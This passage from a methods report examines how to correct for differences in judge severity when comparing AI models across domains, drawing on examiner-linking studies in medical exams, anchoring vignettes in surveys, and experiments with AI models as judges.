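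They also divided the groups between two schools and varied the gap in severity between them. The stricter school's students were always better by an amount equal to that gap, so the two schools' raw averages looked alike. The results below are for four films per examiner, with 80% of examiners taking part.

| Gap in severity between schools | Average error in raw scores | Average error in adjusted scores | Students whose scores became more accurate |
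|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.59 | 49% |
| 5% of the scale (about 1 point) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10% (about 2 points) | 1.06 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 20% (about 4 points) | 2.00 | 0.59 | 92% |

The adjusted scores have the same error in every row. Adjustment removes the gap, however large it is, but adds some error because it estimates severity from a small number of inconsistent scores. When there is no gap, adjustment makes the scores slightly worse.

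A rough calculation shows why. Even with no gap between schools, the average severity of groups of 12 examiners would differ by chance. Individual examiners' severities had a standard deviation of 1.40 points, so the group averages would have a standard deviation of 1.40 / √12 = 0.40. Each group's severity had to be estimated from about 38 film scores, each with a random error of 2.35 points, and some examiners scored no films. These estimates have an error of about 0.43 points, slightly more than the differences they are meant to correct.

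Weak links can do more harm than no links. When there was no gap between the schools, using two films with half the examiners taking part made the error 22% larger, compared with 3% larger when there were no films. Using eight films with all the examiners taking part reduced the error by only 6%. With four films, cutting the examiners' random error to an eighth of its usual size reduced the error by 41%, but no real examiner is that consistent.

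The error in the adjusted scores rose from 0.59 with 12 stations to 0.67 with 18, which is hard to explain because more stations should provide more information. The paper suggests this is because raw scores already contain less error with 18 stations. That could explain why adjustment improved the scores less, but not why the adjusted scores became less accurate.

These results cast doubt on the adjustments in the first Keele exam. If its examiners had joined the eight groups at random, chance and estimation error together would produce a gap of about 1.7 points between the highest and lowest estimates, close to the observed gap of 1.9. Some groups were probably stricter than others, but adjusting for this might have made about as many students' scores less accurate as more accurate. We therefore shouldn't assume that all 18 changed results were corrections.

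The four-school result is more convincing. If examiners at those schools varied as much as those at Keele, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points between the strictest and most lenient schools, but the observed gap was 3.44. In the simulations with six stations, adjustment reduced error by 30% when the gap was 10% of the scale and by 59% when it was 20%. The gap between these schools was about 16% of the scale.

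When sites differ by 5% to 10%, Yeates and McCray advise exam boards to keep the raw scores and use the film scores to find groups that need more training. They advise considering adjustment when the difference is 10% to 20%. This is cautious, because adjustment reduced the average error even at a gap of 5%. But adjustment would also have made about four in ten students' scores less accurate, which is hard to defend to a student who fails as a result.

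### Films, volunteers and the level of performance

An examiner might score a filmed performance differently from a live one. In the first Keele exam, when examiners scored the same performance both ways, their two scores differed by 0.16 points on average. The 95% range was −1.52 to 1.85, so the study could have missed a difference almost as large as the gap between groups.

In the two-site exam, the average difference was −0.28, with an interval of −6.24 to 5.67. Yeates and colleagues call this a confidence interval, but it looks more like the range that contains most individual differences, which this type of analysis usually reports. If so, examiners often changed their score for the same performance by three points or more. The films may not have caused these changes, since the random error in the simulation would produce about as much variation between any two scores.

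If every examiner is a point stricter on films, comparisons between groups don't change, but they do if only some groups are affected. At the first Keele exam, morning examiners scored the films online over the next three weeks, while afternoon examiners scored them on tablets between live students. After correction for the students and stations, scores from the two methods differed by 0.50 points, which could be due to chance. A real difference between the methods would look like a difference in severity between the morning and afternoon groups.

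Examiners also chose whether to score the films, so a group's estimated severity may reflect only its more willing members. At the two-site exam, examiners completed 31% of the film scoring at one site and 63% at the other. Groups seemed to differ by 1.85 points at the first site and 0.62 at the second. The first site may have had less consistent standards, or its estimates may have been noisier. More examiners take part when the films are built into the working day. At the first Keele exam, 90% of the afternoon examiners took part, compared with 63% of those who scored online.

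Finally, severity can change with how good the performance is. Suppose a group is two points too strict with weak students but normal with good ones. If the films show only good students, the group will seem normal, and the students it wrongly failed will get no correction. Using only films of weak students would wrongly add two points to the good students' scores. Yeates and colleagues acknowledge that their model corrected for severity but not for differences in how widely examiners spread their scores. Shared examples should therefore cover the full range of quality, with several near any pass mark.

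### Other ways to link examiners

A shared examiner can also link separate judges. In *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam*, one reference examiner scored surgical stations at five medical schools, alongside a local examiner at each. The reference examiner's scores differed significantly from the local ones, and agreement was low. This method avoids filming, but the comparison depends on the reference examiner staying equally strict at every school.

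Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, trained 12 medical students to perform surgical exam tasks to a defined standard. Examiners' scores can then be compared with that standard, not only with one another. This would be much easier with written AI outputs, because an evaluator can add a known error to an otherwise good answer.

### Anchoring vignettes

In surveys, people usually rate themselves, so no two people rate the same thing. If one person reports "some" influence over the government and another reports "a lot", the second may have more influence or may just have lower expectations. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed asking everyone to also rate the same short fictional cases, called vignettes, on the scale they use for themselves. They recommended asking for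 the self-rating first and then showing the vignettes in random order.

Their vignettes on political influence described people without clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who will win and has promised to act. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

Suppose two people both say they have "some say" in what the government does, and both rate the same cases. The first rates Jane as having "little say" and Alison as having "a lot of say", and so falls between them. The second rates even Moses, who has almost no influence, as having "some say", and so is level with him. Measured against these cases, the first person has more influence than the second, although their self-ratings are the same.

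King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. The Chinese respondents reported having more say in government, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Adjusting for how respondents rated the vignettes reversed the result. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

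Eyesight, unlike political influence, could be checked against an independent measure. In surveys in Slovakia and China, people rated how well they could recognise someone across a road, and half of them also took an eye-chart test. The test showed that the Chinese respondents had considerably worse vision, but their self-ratings were almost the same as the Slovak ones. Using the vignettes moved the comparison towards the test result.

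### Two assumptions and their tests

The method assumes *vignette equivalence*, meaning that everyone understands a vignette the same way, apart from random error. This assumption would fail if some people thought Jane's story was about elections and others thought it was about personal connections. The method also assumes *response consistency*, meaning that people apply the same standard to the vignettes and to themselves. This assumption would fail if someone expected more influence for themselves than for the people in the stories.

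The simplest check is whether people put the vignettes in the intended order. This is a weak test, because two groups can agree on the order and still disagree about how far apart the vignettes are. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell proposed a stricter test. If everyone understands the vignettes alike, the perceived distance between any two of them shouldn't vary systematically with people's characteristics, such as age or education.

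Testing response consistency requires an objective measure of what people are rating. If the measure is good enough, people with the same result who rate themselves differently must be using different standards. The researcher can then check whether those standards match the ones people applied to the vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected both assumptions for older English people's ratings of their memory and physical abilities, though a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental abilities.

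Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, ran similar tests on people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Average ratings mostly followed the intended order, but the stricter test showed that vignette equivalence failed between countries. It held within some, including India and most of the African countries. Response consistency also failed at the three sites with objective measures such as walking speed and word recall. The researchers conclude that vignettes could not be used to compare these countries.

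Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, likewise say that the assumptions are often violated. A failed test doesn't prove that adjustment does more harm than good, since a large survey can detect a small violation and adjustment did improve the eye-chart comparison. But the failures between countries suggest that the method may also be unreliable for comparing professions, because it is least dependable between the groups that differ most.

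### Using shared outputs to link AI judges

For AI evaluations, the shared examples would be anchor outputs. Filming at the two-site exam took about 12 hours of technicians' time, but AI outputs are already in writing, and every judge can see the same version. An evaluator can also hide the anchors among other outputs. This makes response consistency more plausible than in a survey, where people always know whether they are rating themselves or a stranger.

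Together, the two methods suggest four conditions for a valid link between judges:

- Both judges can recognise what is good and bad about the anchor outputs.
- Each judge is as strict with the anchors as with the other outputs they score, and doesn't change standards in between.
- The anchors cover the range of quality in the evaluation.
- The difference in severity is large compared with the error in estimating it.

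Two lawyers scoring the same legal memos can meet all four conditions, but a lawyer and a physician usually can't meet the first, which is the main obstacle to linking domains. Suppose an AI gives a clear, confident medical answer that recommends ten times the safe dose. On a scale from 1 to 7, the physician gives it a 1 because of the dose, while the lawyer doesn't notice the error and gives it a 6.

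From this, the Rasch model would estimate that the lawyer is lenient and the physician severe. It would then lower the AI model's legal scores relative to its medical ones, even if the lawyer is very strict about legal work. The software would give no warning, because an output scored by both judges connects them whether or not both understand it. Adding more medical answers of this kind would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

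In VESCA, examiners scored only films of the task they had just examined. Its results therefore support linking two physicians who score medical answers, but they don't show that a physician can be linked to a lawyer.

One way around the obstacle is to use anchors that both judges can understand. Health surveys provide some support for this. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used vignettes about general matters such as pain and fatigue. It cited earlier work by Grol-Prokopczyk, which found that general vignettes were less likely than disease-specific ones to break the two assumptions. For a lawyer and a physician, a general anchor might be a letter to a customer explaining a delayed delivery.

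Such a letter could show which judge is stricter about clarity or tone, but not which is stricter about professional accuracy. A judge can be strict on one criterion and lenient on another, as the psychiatrists who scored mental-health responses showed. General anchors can therefore link scores only on criteria that both judges can assess.

Anchors could also come from subjects where the professions overlap, such as a patient's consent to treatment, although each judge might still assess only the part of the answer in their own field. A person qualified in both medicine and law could also link the two specialists by scoring outputs from each domain, much as the reference examiner linked the five medical schools. That link would be valid only if the person was equally strict in both fields, which researchers could not determine from the scores alone.

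## Experiments with AI models as judges

Lawyers and physicians can't easily score each other's material, but an AI model can score both kinds at little cost, which would give every domain one judge in common. That judge can link the human judges only if it is equally strict in every domain, and experiments give good reason to doubt that it is.

### How the link would work

In the earlier example, a physician gave two AI models an average score of 4.05 in medicine, and a lawyer gave them an average of 3.45 in law. Suppose an AI judge scores all of these outputs.

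| | Medicine | Law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge's average | 4.05 | 3.45 | 0.60 |
| AI judge's average | 4.25 | 4.05 | 0.20 |
| How much stricter the human is than the AI judge | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Human average, adjusted to the physician's standard | 4.05 | 3.85 | 0.20 |

If the AI judge is equally strict in both domains, the lawyer is 0.4 points stricter than the physician, and the models are only 0.2 points worse at law. The AI judge's overall strictness doesn't affect this result. If it gave every output an extra half point, both gaps in the third row would grow by half a point and the difference between them would still be 0.4.

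The adjusted difference of 0.20 between law and medicine is the difference between the AI judge's own scores in the two domains. The human scores still help determine which model is better within each domain, but they no longer affect the comparison between domains. An evaluator who uses this link relies on the AI judge's scores to measure how much worse the models are at law than at medicine.

Now suppose the AI judge is more lenient in law, perhaps because it misses invented citations that a lawyer would catch. The same four averages then mean something else:

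| AI judge in law, compared with medicine | Lawyer compared with physician | Models' real shortfall in law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 stricter | 0.6 stricter | 0.0 |
| Equally strict | 0.4 stricter | 0.2 |
| 0.2 more lenient | 0.2 stricter | 0.4 |
| 0.4 more lenient | Equally strict | 0.6 |

In the last row, the unadjusted human scores were right all along, and the adjustment hid two-thirds of a real weakness.

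In educational testing, *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (2025) uses AI graders to fill in missing human scores.

### AI judges differ in severity

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared ten AI models with two certified human examiners. All twelve scored the same 120 pieces of writing by 30 American students of Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 6. For overall quality, the AI judges' severities ranged from −0.37 logits (ChatGPT 3.5) to 1.25 (Gemini 2.0). The human examiners' severities were −0.81 and −0.20.

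A much larger study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), found a similar spread. Sunkavalli registered the analysis plan before collecting data, then had 12 AI models each score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times. On the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. Yet all the models' scores correlated about equally with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

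These differences in severity wouldn't affect a link if each AI judge were equally strict in every domain. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, the judges' severity varied little across the eight essay topics, with a standard deviation of about 16 points per topic, compared with 64 points between judges. An AI judge could therefore probably link two people who marked different topics in this exam. But all eight topics called for the same kind of essay, and the judges scored them with the same rubric.

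### Does severity carry over to other material?

Sunkavalli also had 11 of the models score four sets of English school essays. Each set had its own task, rubric and scale, and two trained people had scored every essay. The table shows the gap for three of the AI judges as a percentage of each set's score range.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, stricter than the humans by | 42.3 | 26.7 | 31.9 | 24.5 |
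| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter by | 21.3 | 10.9 | 31.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, stricter by | 23.4 | 8.0 | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| Gap between the two human scorers | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

All 11 AI judges were closer to the human scores on set 8 than on set 7. The human scorers may have been stricter on set 8, which is the conclusion one would draw from a link, or the AI judges may all have become more lenient. The gaps alone are consistent with either explanation.

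But a stricter human scorer can't explain why the AI judges' gaps changed by such different amounts, because it would narrow every gap equally. Haiku's gap shrank by 7 percentage points and Qwen's by 30, so the severity of at least one of these models must have changed substantially. Anyone with two or more AI judges can make this check without hiring another person. However, equal changes wouldn't show that the human scorer had become stricter, because AI judges that move together may share a bias.

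*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an evaluation with a different expert in each domain. It covers more than 1,300 AI-written proofs in ten branches of university mathematics. Forty-eight experts scored proofs from 0 to 1 in the branches where they had published, and seven AI judges scored proofs in every branch. In combinatorics, the average score from Llama 4 Maverick was 0.36 higher than the experts' average, and the average from Qwen 2.5 Max was 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 averaged 0.15 lower than the experts and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.14 lower.

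These reversals did not show up in the overall figures. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs and the experts passed 67.7%, the closest match of any AI judge. But its average ranged from 0.14 below the experts' in one branch to 0.20 above it in another. On a scale from 1 to 5, that range would be about 1.4 points, more than twice the gap between medicine and law in the example.

Gonzalez and colleagues think the AI judges are at fault. In combinatorics the models seem to reward proofs that look rigorous, and in complex analysis they penalise missing steps that experts regard as common knowledge. This is plausible, but the experts in complex analysis may also have been more generous than those in combinatorics. The limits of the scale could also explain part of the pattern, since a judge can't inflate the score of a proof that already deserves a 1.

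An AI judge's severity can depend on what a text is about, even when the task stays the same. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate 5,990 social media comments and tested whether each model's severity changed with which of 14 groups a comment was about. It shifted significantly in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. The comparison relied on human ratings of the same comments, so some of these shifts may come from the human judges rather than the models.

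### Different criteria

Medicine and law also need different criteria, and an AI judge can be strict on one criterion and lenient on another. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 scored students an average of 0.10 points below the two examiners on task completion but 0.85 points below them on language use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more consistent, averaging 0.39 and 0.29 points below them. Some AI judges may therefore be far better links than others, but choosing one requires human scores on both criteria.

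*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* tested whether the same things are hard to score for people and AI judges. It used 17 fairly small models and 1,600 news summaries, and counted a judgment as hard if the scores stayed far from what the many-facet Rasch model predicted. Checking a summary's facts against the article was hard for the AI judges in 75% of cases and for the people in 51%, while judging its coherence was hard for the AI judges in 35% and for the people in 57%.

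This could mean that the AI judges were erratic when checking facts, which would make a link less precise but wouldn't bias it if the evaluator had enough outputs. But the analysis gave each judge one severity for all four criteria, so a judge who was strict on facts and lenient on coherence would also have given scores far from the predictions. That kind of error does bias a link, and the study can't distinguish it from erratic judging.

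### Different quality

An AI judge can be an unreliable link between two domains even if it understands both equally well. On two of Sunkavalli's four English essay sets, all 11 AI judges were stricter with strong essays than with weak ones, relative to a human scorer. If an AI judge does this across domains, it will make a weak domain look closer to a strong one than it is, and the evaluator will wrongly attribute the rest of the difference to a strict human judge. The pattern was reversed on another set, so a standard correction won't work.

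In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four AI models score treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The models scored seven aspects of each recommendation, such as dosage, side effects and cost, from 0 to 100. They scored each recommendation once with a rubric written for that patient and once without a patient-specific rubric.

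Without the rubric, the average for every aspect was between 74 and 78. With it, the averages ranged from 27 to 66. The smallest drop was 7.69 points, for how well the treatment suited the patient's other illnesses, and the largest was 49.64, for whether it met South Korea's insurance rules on cost.

An AI judge that gives about 75 to everything would be a terrible link. It would score all domains about the same, so the adjustment would treat every difference between the human averages as a difference in severity. The rubric avoids this but brings back an older problem, because the rubric for law may be more demanding than the one for medicine. With the rubric, Baek and colleagues also changed the scoring method from a single score out of 100 to 0, 1 or 2 for each required element, so the drop can't be attributed to the rubric's content alone.

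### Instructions and versions

The rubric affected the four judges differently. Gemma-4's average fell by 46 points and Nemotron's by 22. Severity therefore depends on the combination of model and instructions, so an evaluator can't measure it in one setup and apply the result to another. Even small changes to the setup can affect severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked MiniMax M2.5 their ten questions one at a time instead of all together, its severity moved from −0.40 to −1.03 logits, though most of the other models moved by less than 0.2.

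New versions of a model can be just as disruptive. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer models were not reliably closer to the human scores, and Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of all 12. If a company replaced Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 after an evaluator scored medicine but before they scored law, the drop of 133 points, equivalent to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, would look like a weakness in law.

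An evaluator can prevent this problem fairly easily by scoring every domain with the same version of the judge in the same week, and by rescoring a fixed set of outputs whenever the version might have changed. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change required about 100. Averaging several runs of the same judge doesn't help, because its severity is the same in each run.

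### Estimating judge effects alongside the result

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, have proposed a way to analyse such data. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use one regression to estimate both how the AI models perform and how the judges behave:

underlying score = overall average + judge effect + model effect

The underlying score is continuous, and a set of cut points divides it into the scores that judges give. A positive judge effect means the judge is lenient, the opposite of the sign convention for severity in the Rasch model. In the paper's example, a researcher and an AI judge both score 100 answers, 50 from each of two models. A single analysis then estimates which model is better and how much the two judges differ in leniency, with a range of plausible values for each. All the paper's data are simulated,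 so the paper demonstrates the method but doesn't measure any real judge.

Analysts can add a term to the equation for each combination of judge and model, which can show whether an AI judge favours models from its own family. With many judges, they can group them as human or AI and pull the estimates for judges with few scores towards their group's average. They can also remove the judge effects and recalculate agreement. In one simulation, this raised Krippendorff's alpha substantially from below zero, because most of the disagreement came from constant differences between judges.

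To link medicine and law through the AI judge, an evaluator would add a domain effect and a term for any change in the AI judge's severity between domains. The scores can't determine the second term because they give only four averages, two from the human judges and two from the AI judge. Those are just enough to estimate quality in medicine, quality in law and the two human severities, all relative to the AI judge, and a change in the AI judge's severity would be a fifth unknown.

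A Bayesian analysis can still include the AI judge by assuming how much its severity typically varies between domains. The human judges and the AI judge each provide an imperfect estimate of the gap between medicine and law, and the analysis averages the two, giving more weight to the estimate expected to vary less. The table uses the earlier variance of 0.08 for severity between human judges. It also assumes many outputs, no difference in average strictness between the two professions, and no prior expectation about the size of the gap.

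| Assumed variance of the AI judge's severity between domains | Weight on the AI judge's gap of 0.2 | Estimated gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.08 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.32 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| No AI judge | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

This is a more sensible use of an AI judge than treating it as a perfect link. Even if the AI judge's severity varied between domains as much as people's does, using it would cut the standard error from 0.40 to 0.28. But this result depends heavily on how much the judge's severity is assumed to vary, so the evaluator needs a way to measure that variance.

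### Testing the link with more human scores

One way is to have several people score the same outputs in a few of the domains. Suppose the averages of 4.05 and 3.45 came from five physicians and five lawyers. The AI judge would still be 0.2 points more generous than the physicians and 0.6 more generous than the lawyers. With one person in each domain, the 0.4 difference between these gaps is unremarkable, because the difference in severity between two random judges has a standard deviation of 0.4. With five in each, individual differences in severity largely average out, and the standard deviation falls to 0.18. The choice of people would then be unlikely to explain a difference of 0.4, and the AI judge would probably be more lenient in law than in medicine.

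Lawyers as a profession might also be stricter than physicians, and larger panels wouldn't rule that out. A second test avoids this problem by using neighbouring domains whose experts can score some of each other's work, such as medicine and pharmacy. The evaluator uses the AI judge to predict how much stricter the pharmacist is than the physician, then checks the prediction on anchor outputs that both people score. If the predicted difference is 0.5 points and the difference on the shared outputs is 0.1, the AI judge's severity has probably changed by about 0.4 points between the two domains. With 100 outputs for each of the three comparisons, and an AI judge whose random errors are about as large as a person's, that discrepancy would be 2.5 times its standard error.

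Repeating this test with several pairs of domains would show how large the AI judge's errors usually are. Subtracting random error from the average squared discrepancy and halving the result gives an estimate of the variance that the table above requires. The estimate would probably be too low for medicine and law, because an AI judge's severity is least likely to change between domains close enough for experts to share work.

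## Comparing domains when each has one judge

In the earlier invented table, two AI models average 4.05 in medicine and 3.45 in law, with one judge in each domain. An evaluator can widen the margin of error around that 0.6-point gap, collect extra scores that link the two judges, or have both judges score human work too. Widening the margin needs no new data, so it makes sense to start there.

### How uncertain the gap is

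The evaluator first needs an estimate of how much severity varies between judges, which has to come from another study. The overall averages of the three psychiatrists who scored mental-health responses had a standard deviation of 0.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the physician and the lawyer come from a population of judges with that spread, the difference between their severities has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.29 = 0.41. About 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 × 0.41 = 0.80 points of zero.

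The gap is therefore 0.6 ± 0.80. The models could be anywhere from 1.4 points worse at law than at medicine to 0.2 points better. If each judge had scored 200 outputs, chance differences between outputs would barely widen this range.

Three psychiatrists are also a very small sample. If severities are normally distributed, the 95% range for their standard deviation is about 0.15 to 1.8, so the evaluator should show the result for several values in that range.

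| Assumed standard deviation of severity | Margin for the gap | Range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | ±0.42 | 0.18 to 1.02 |
| 0.29 | ±0.80 | −0.20 to 1.40 |
| 0.45 | ±1.25 | −0.65 to 1.85 |
| 1.8 | ±5.0 | Wider than the whole scale |

The last row is not believable. Even if half the judges gave only 1s and the other half only 5s, the standard deviation would be just 2.

Larger studies help narrow the range. On a 1-to-5 scale, severity had a standard deviation of about 0.26 among the HealthBench physicians and about 0.27 among the Keele medical examiners. For the German essay judges it was roughly 0.45, estimated from the distance between the strictest and the most lenient. None of these people scored this evaluation's outputs, but 0.25 to 0.45 is a reasonable guess for the judges who did. That range gives margins of ±0.69 to ±1.25 on the gap between two domains, and even with the smallest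 margin, the true gap could be zero.

Medicine and law are also the highest- and lowest-scoring of three domains, and an evaluator who compares the extremes will tend to find a large gap. With a standard deviation of 0.29, three judges scoring three equally good domains would produce an average gap of 0.49 points between the top and bottom domains. For a gap chosen this way, the margin should be about ±0.96 instead of ±0.80.

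### How much severity would erase the finding

In a tipping-point analysis, the evaluator calculates how large a difference in severity between judges would erase a finding, then considers whether a difference that large is likely. The last two columns of the table below give the chance that two randomly chosen judges differ by at least that much in the direction that would erase the finding.

| Finding | What would erase it | Chance if the standard deviation is 0.29 | Chance if it is 0.45 |
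|---|---|---|---|
| Law is worse than medicine | Lawyer 0.60 stricter than physician | 7% | 17% |
| Tutoring is worse than medicine | Teacher 0.35 stricter than physician | 20% | 29% |
| Law is worse than tutoring | Lawyer 0.25 stricter than teacher | 27% | 35% |
| Model A beats Model B in law | No constant difference in severity | – | – |

The 7% is not the probability that law is as good as medicine, which also depends on how often AI models have large gaps between domains. The evaluator may have no good way to estimate that. The table still shows which findings are fragile. Differences between the judges could easily explain the order of law and tutoring, but they would explain the gap between medicine and law only if the two judges were a fairly unusual pair.

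The evaluator can also calculate how little judges would have to differ in severity for the usual 95% margin to exclude zero. For medicine and law, the standard deviation of severity would have to be below 0.22, which is smaller than in any of the four studies above.

The same analysis applies to pass marks. If 3 counts as acceptable, Model A's 3.5 in law passes by half a point, but if the lawyer is half a point more lenient than average, that leniency accounts for the whole margin.

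### How many anchor outputs to use

To do better, the evaluator has to measure the difference in severity. Suppose the physician and the lawyer both score 20 anchor outputs, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. This error includes disagreements about particular outputs as well as inconsistency. The average difference between the judges then has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2 / 20) = 0.19 points, which gives a margin of ±0.37 points.

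If the physician turns out to be 0.4 points more lenient, the gap shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.2. The remaining gap could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.57, so the evaluator still can't say that law is worse. But the anchors do make a gap of a full point very unlikely.

The number of anchors needed for a given margin is:

anchors = 2 × (1.96 × 0.6 / margin)²

A margin of ±0.2 takes about 70 anchors, and ±0.1 takes nearly 280. If the judges' error were twice as large, at 1.2 points per score, each margin would take four times as many anchors.

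With very few anchors, correcting for the full measured difference barely reduces the error. Five anchors leave an error of 0.38 points, compared with 0.41 for no correction. Correcting through a weak link can add about as much error as it removes, as Yeates and McCray also found in simulations of VESCA, the method that links examiners through films.

A partial correction avoids most of this harm. The evaluator multiplies the measured difference by a weight that grows with the number of anchors. The weights below assume that severity has a standard deviation of 0.29.

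| Anchors | Margin after full correction | Share of the difference to correct | Margin after partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.74 | 54% | ±0.55 |
| 10 | ±0.53 | 70% | ±0.44 |
| 20 | ±0.37 | 82% | ±0.34 |
| 50 | ±0.24 | 92% | ±0.23 |
| 100 | ±0.17 | 96% | ±0.16 |

With 20 anchors and a measured difference of 0.4, the partial correction is 0.33 points and the remaining gap is 0.27. With 50 or more anchors, the two methods give almost the same answer.

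All of this assumes both judges can properly assess the anchors, so anchors for medicine and law would have to come from topics both fields cover, such as patient consent.

### More judges, a shared judge or rotation

A second lawyer avoids the problem of competence, and having that lawyer rescore a sample of the legal outputs is nearly as good as having them rescore every one. Suppose a second judge in each domain scores 50 of the 200 outputs, and the evaluator uses the difference between the two judges on those 50 to estimate what their average would have been for all 200. The margin for the gap between medicine and law then falls from ±0.80 to ±0.59. Rescoring all 200 would take four times the work and reduce the margin only to ±0.57.

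Spending the money on more judges is better than spending it on rescoring everything. Rescoring takes 400 extra scores across the two domains. Four extra judges in each domain, each scoring the same 50 outputs, would provide the same number of extra scores, and the margin would then be ±0.42.

Someone qualified in both law and medicine can show whether lawyers as a group are stricter than physicians, provided that the person is equally strict in both fields. Adding judges within each profession doesn't reveal this difference. If the person scores 40 outputs from each domain, the evaluator can compare the physician and the lawyer through those scores, with a margin of ±0.37. This takes twice as many outputs per domain as direct anchors would, because the estimate combines two comparisons, each with its own error. If people's strictness typically changes by 0.2 points from one field to another,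 the margin grows to ±0.54. An AI judge used as a link may also be stricter in one field than in the other, as the previous section explained.

Rotating judges across domains removes the need for double scoring. If three judges each score a random third of the outputs in each domain, every domain average contains the same mix of strict and lenient judges, and constant differences in severity cancel out. With 200 outputs per domain, chance differences between outputs still leave a margin of about ±0.18. Judges should alternate between domains, because if everyone scored medicine in the first week and law in the last, drift in their severity would look like a difference in quality.

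| Method for medicine and law | Extra scores | Margin due to severity | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | ±0.80 | Judges vary as much as the psychiatrists did |
| 20 new anchors scored by both judges | 40 | ±0.37 | Both judges understand the anchors |
| One person qualified in both fields | 80 | ±0.37 | That person is equally strict in both |
| One more judge per domain, 50 outputs each | 100 | ±0.59 | The professions are equally strict on average |
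| Four more judges per domain, 50 outputs each | 400 | ±0.42 | The professions are equally strict on average |
| Rotation | 0 | None | Every judge can score every domain |

Yang and colleagues value lawyers' time at roughly $200 an hour. If each score takes an hour at $200, the anchors cost $8,000, the doubly qualified judge $16,000 and the eight extra judges $80,000.

Rotation is the best choice when it is possible. It suits neighbouring domains, such as medicine and pharmacy, or criteria that don't need specialist knowledge, but a physician and a lawyer can't swap specialist work. A chain of neighbouring domains can also connect more distant ones, though the errors accumulate. With a margin of ±0.37 on each link, from medicine to pharmacy and from pharmacy to chemistry, the margin between medicine and chemistry is ±0.53.

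### Scoring human work as well

Each judge can also score work by human professionals, mixed in with the AI outputs and without labels. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Model B | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Model A compared with humans | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Model B compared with humans | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Model A is 0.2 points below the professionals in both domains. The lawyer's strictness lowers the professionals' scores as much as the AI scores, so it cancels out, just as it does when one judge compares two models. Model B's raw score is lower in law, but relative to the professionals it is weaker in medicine.

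The raw scores were meant to show whether a model's legal work is as good as its medical work. The comparison with humans instead shows how far the model is from a professional in each field. A law firm deciding whether to give a task to a lawyer or an AI probably cares more about the second comparison. A regulator who wants to know whether the advice is safe may not, since a model can match human work that isn't good enough.

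The human scores show that the lawyer is 0.7 points stricter than the physician only if the human legal work was as good as the human medical work. The lawyers who did the legal work may have been less experienced, or have had an hour for a job that normally takes a day. Such differences also affect the comparison between the model and professionals, because weak human work in law would make the model's legal work look closer to professional quality than it is. The evaluator has replaced uncertainty about the judges with uncertainty about the people who did the work, which is easier to check because the evaluator can set their experience, pay and time by the same rule in every domain and publish the details.

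Judges also have to treat human and AI work alike, but they may react to differences in style even when the work is unlabelled. A simple check is to ask judges, after they finish scoring, to guess which outputs came from humans. If they are right far more often than chance, something other than labels revealed the source.

Human work is expensive to collect in large enough numbers. With 100 outputs from Model A and 100 from professionals in each domain, the difference between the two shortfalls has a margin of error of about ±0.36. With 20 human outputs per domain, the margin grows to ±0.63. Giving the model and the professionals the same tasks would reduce these margins, but Model B's shortfalls of 0.5 and 0.3 would probably still be too close to tell apart.

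### GDPval

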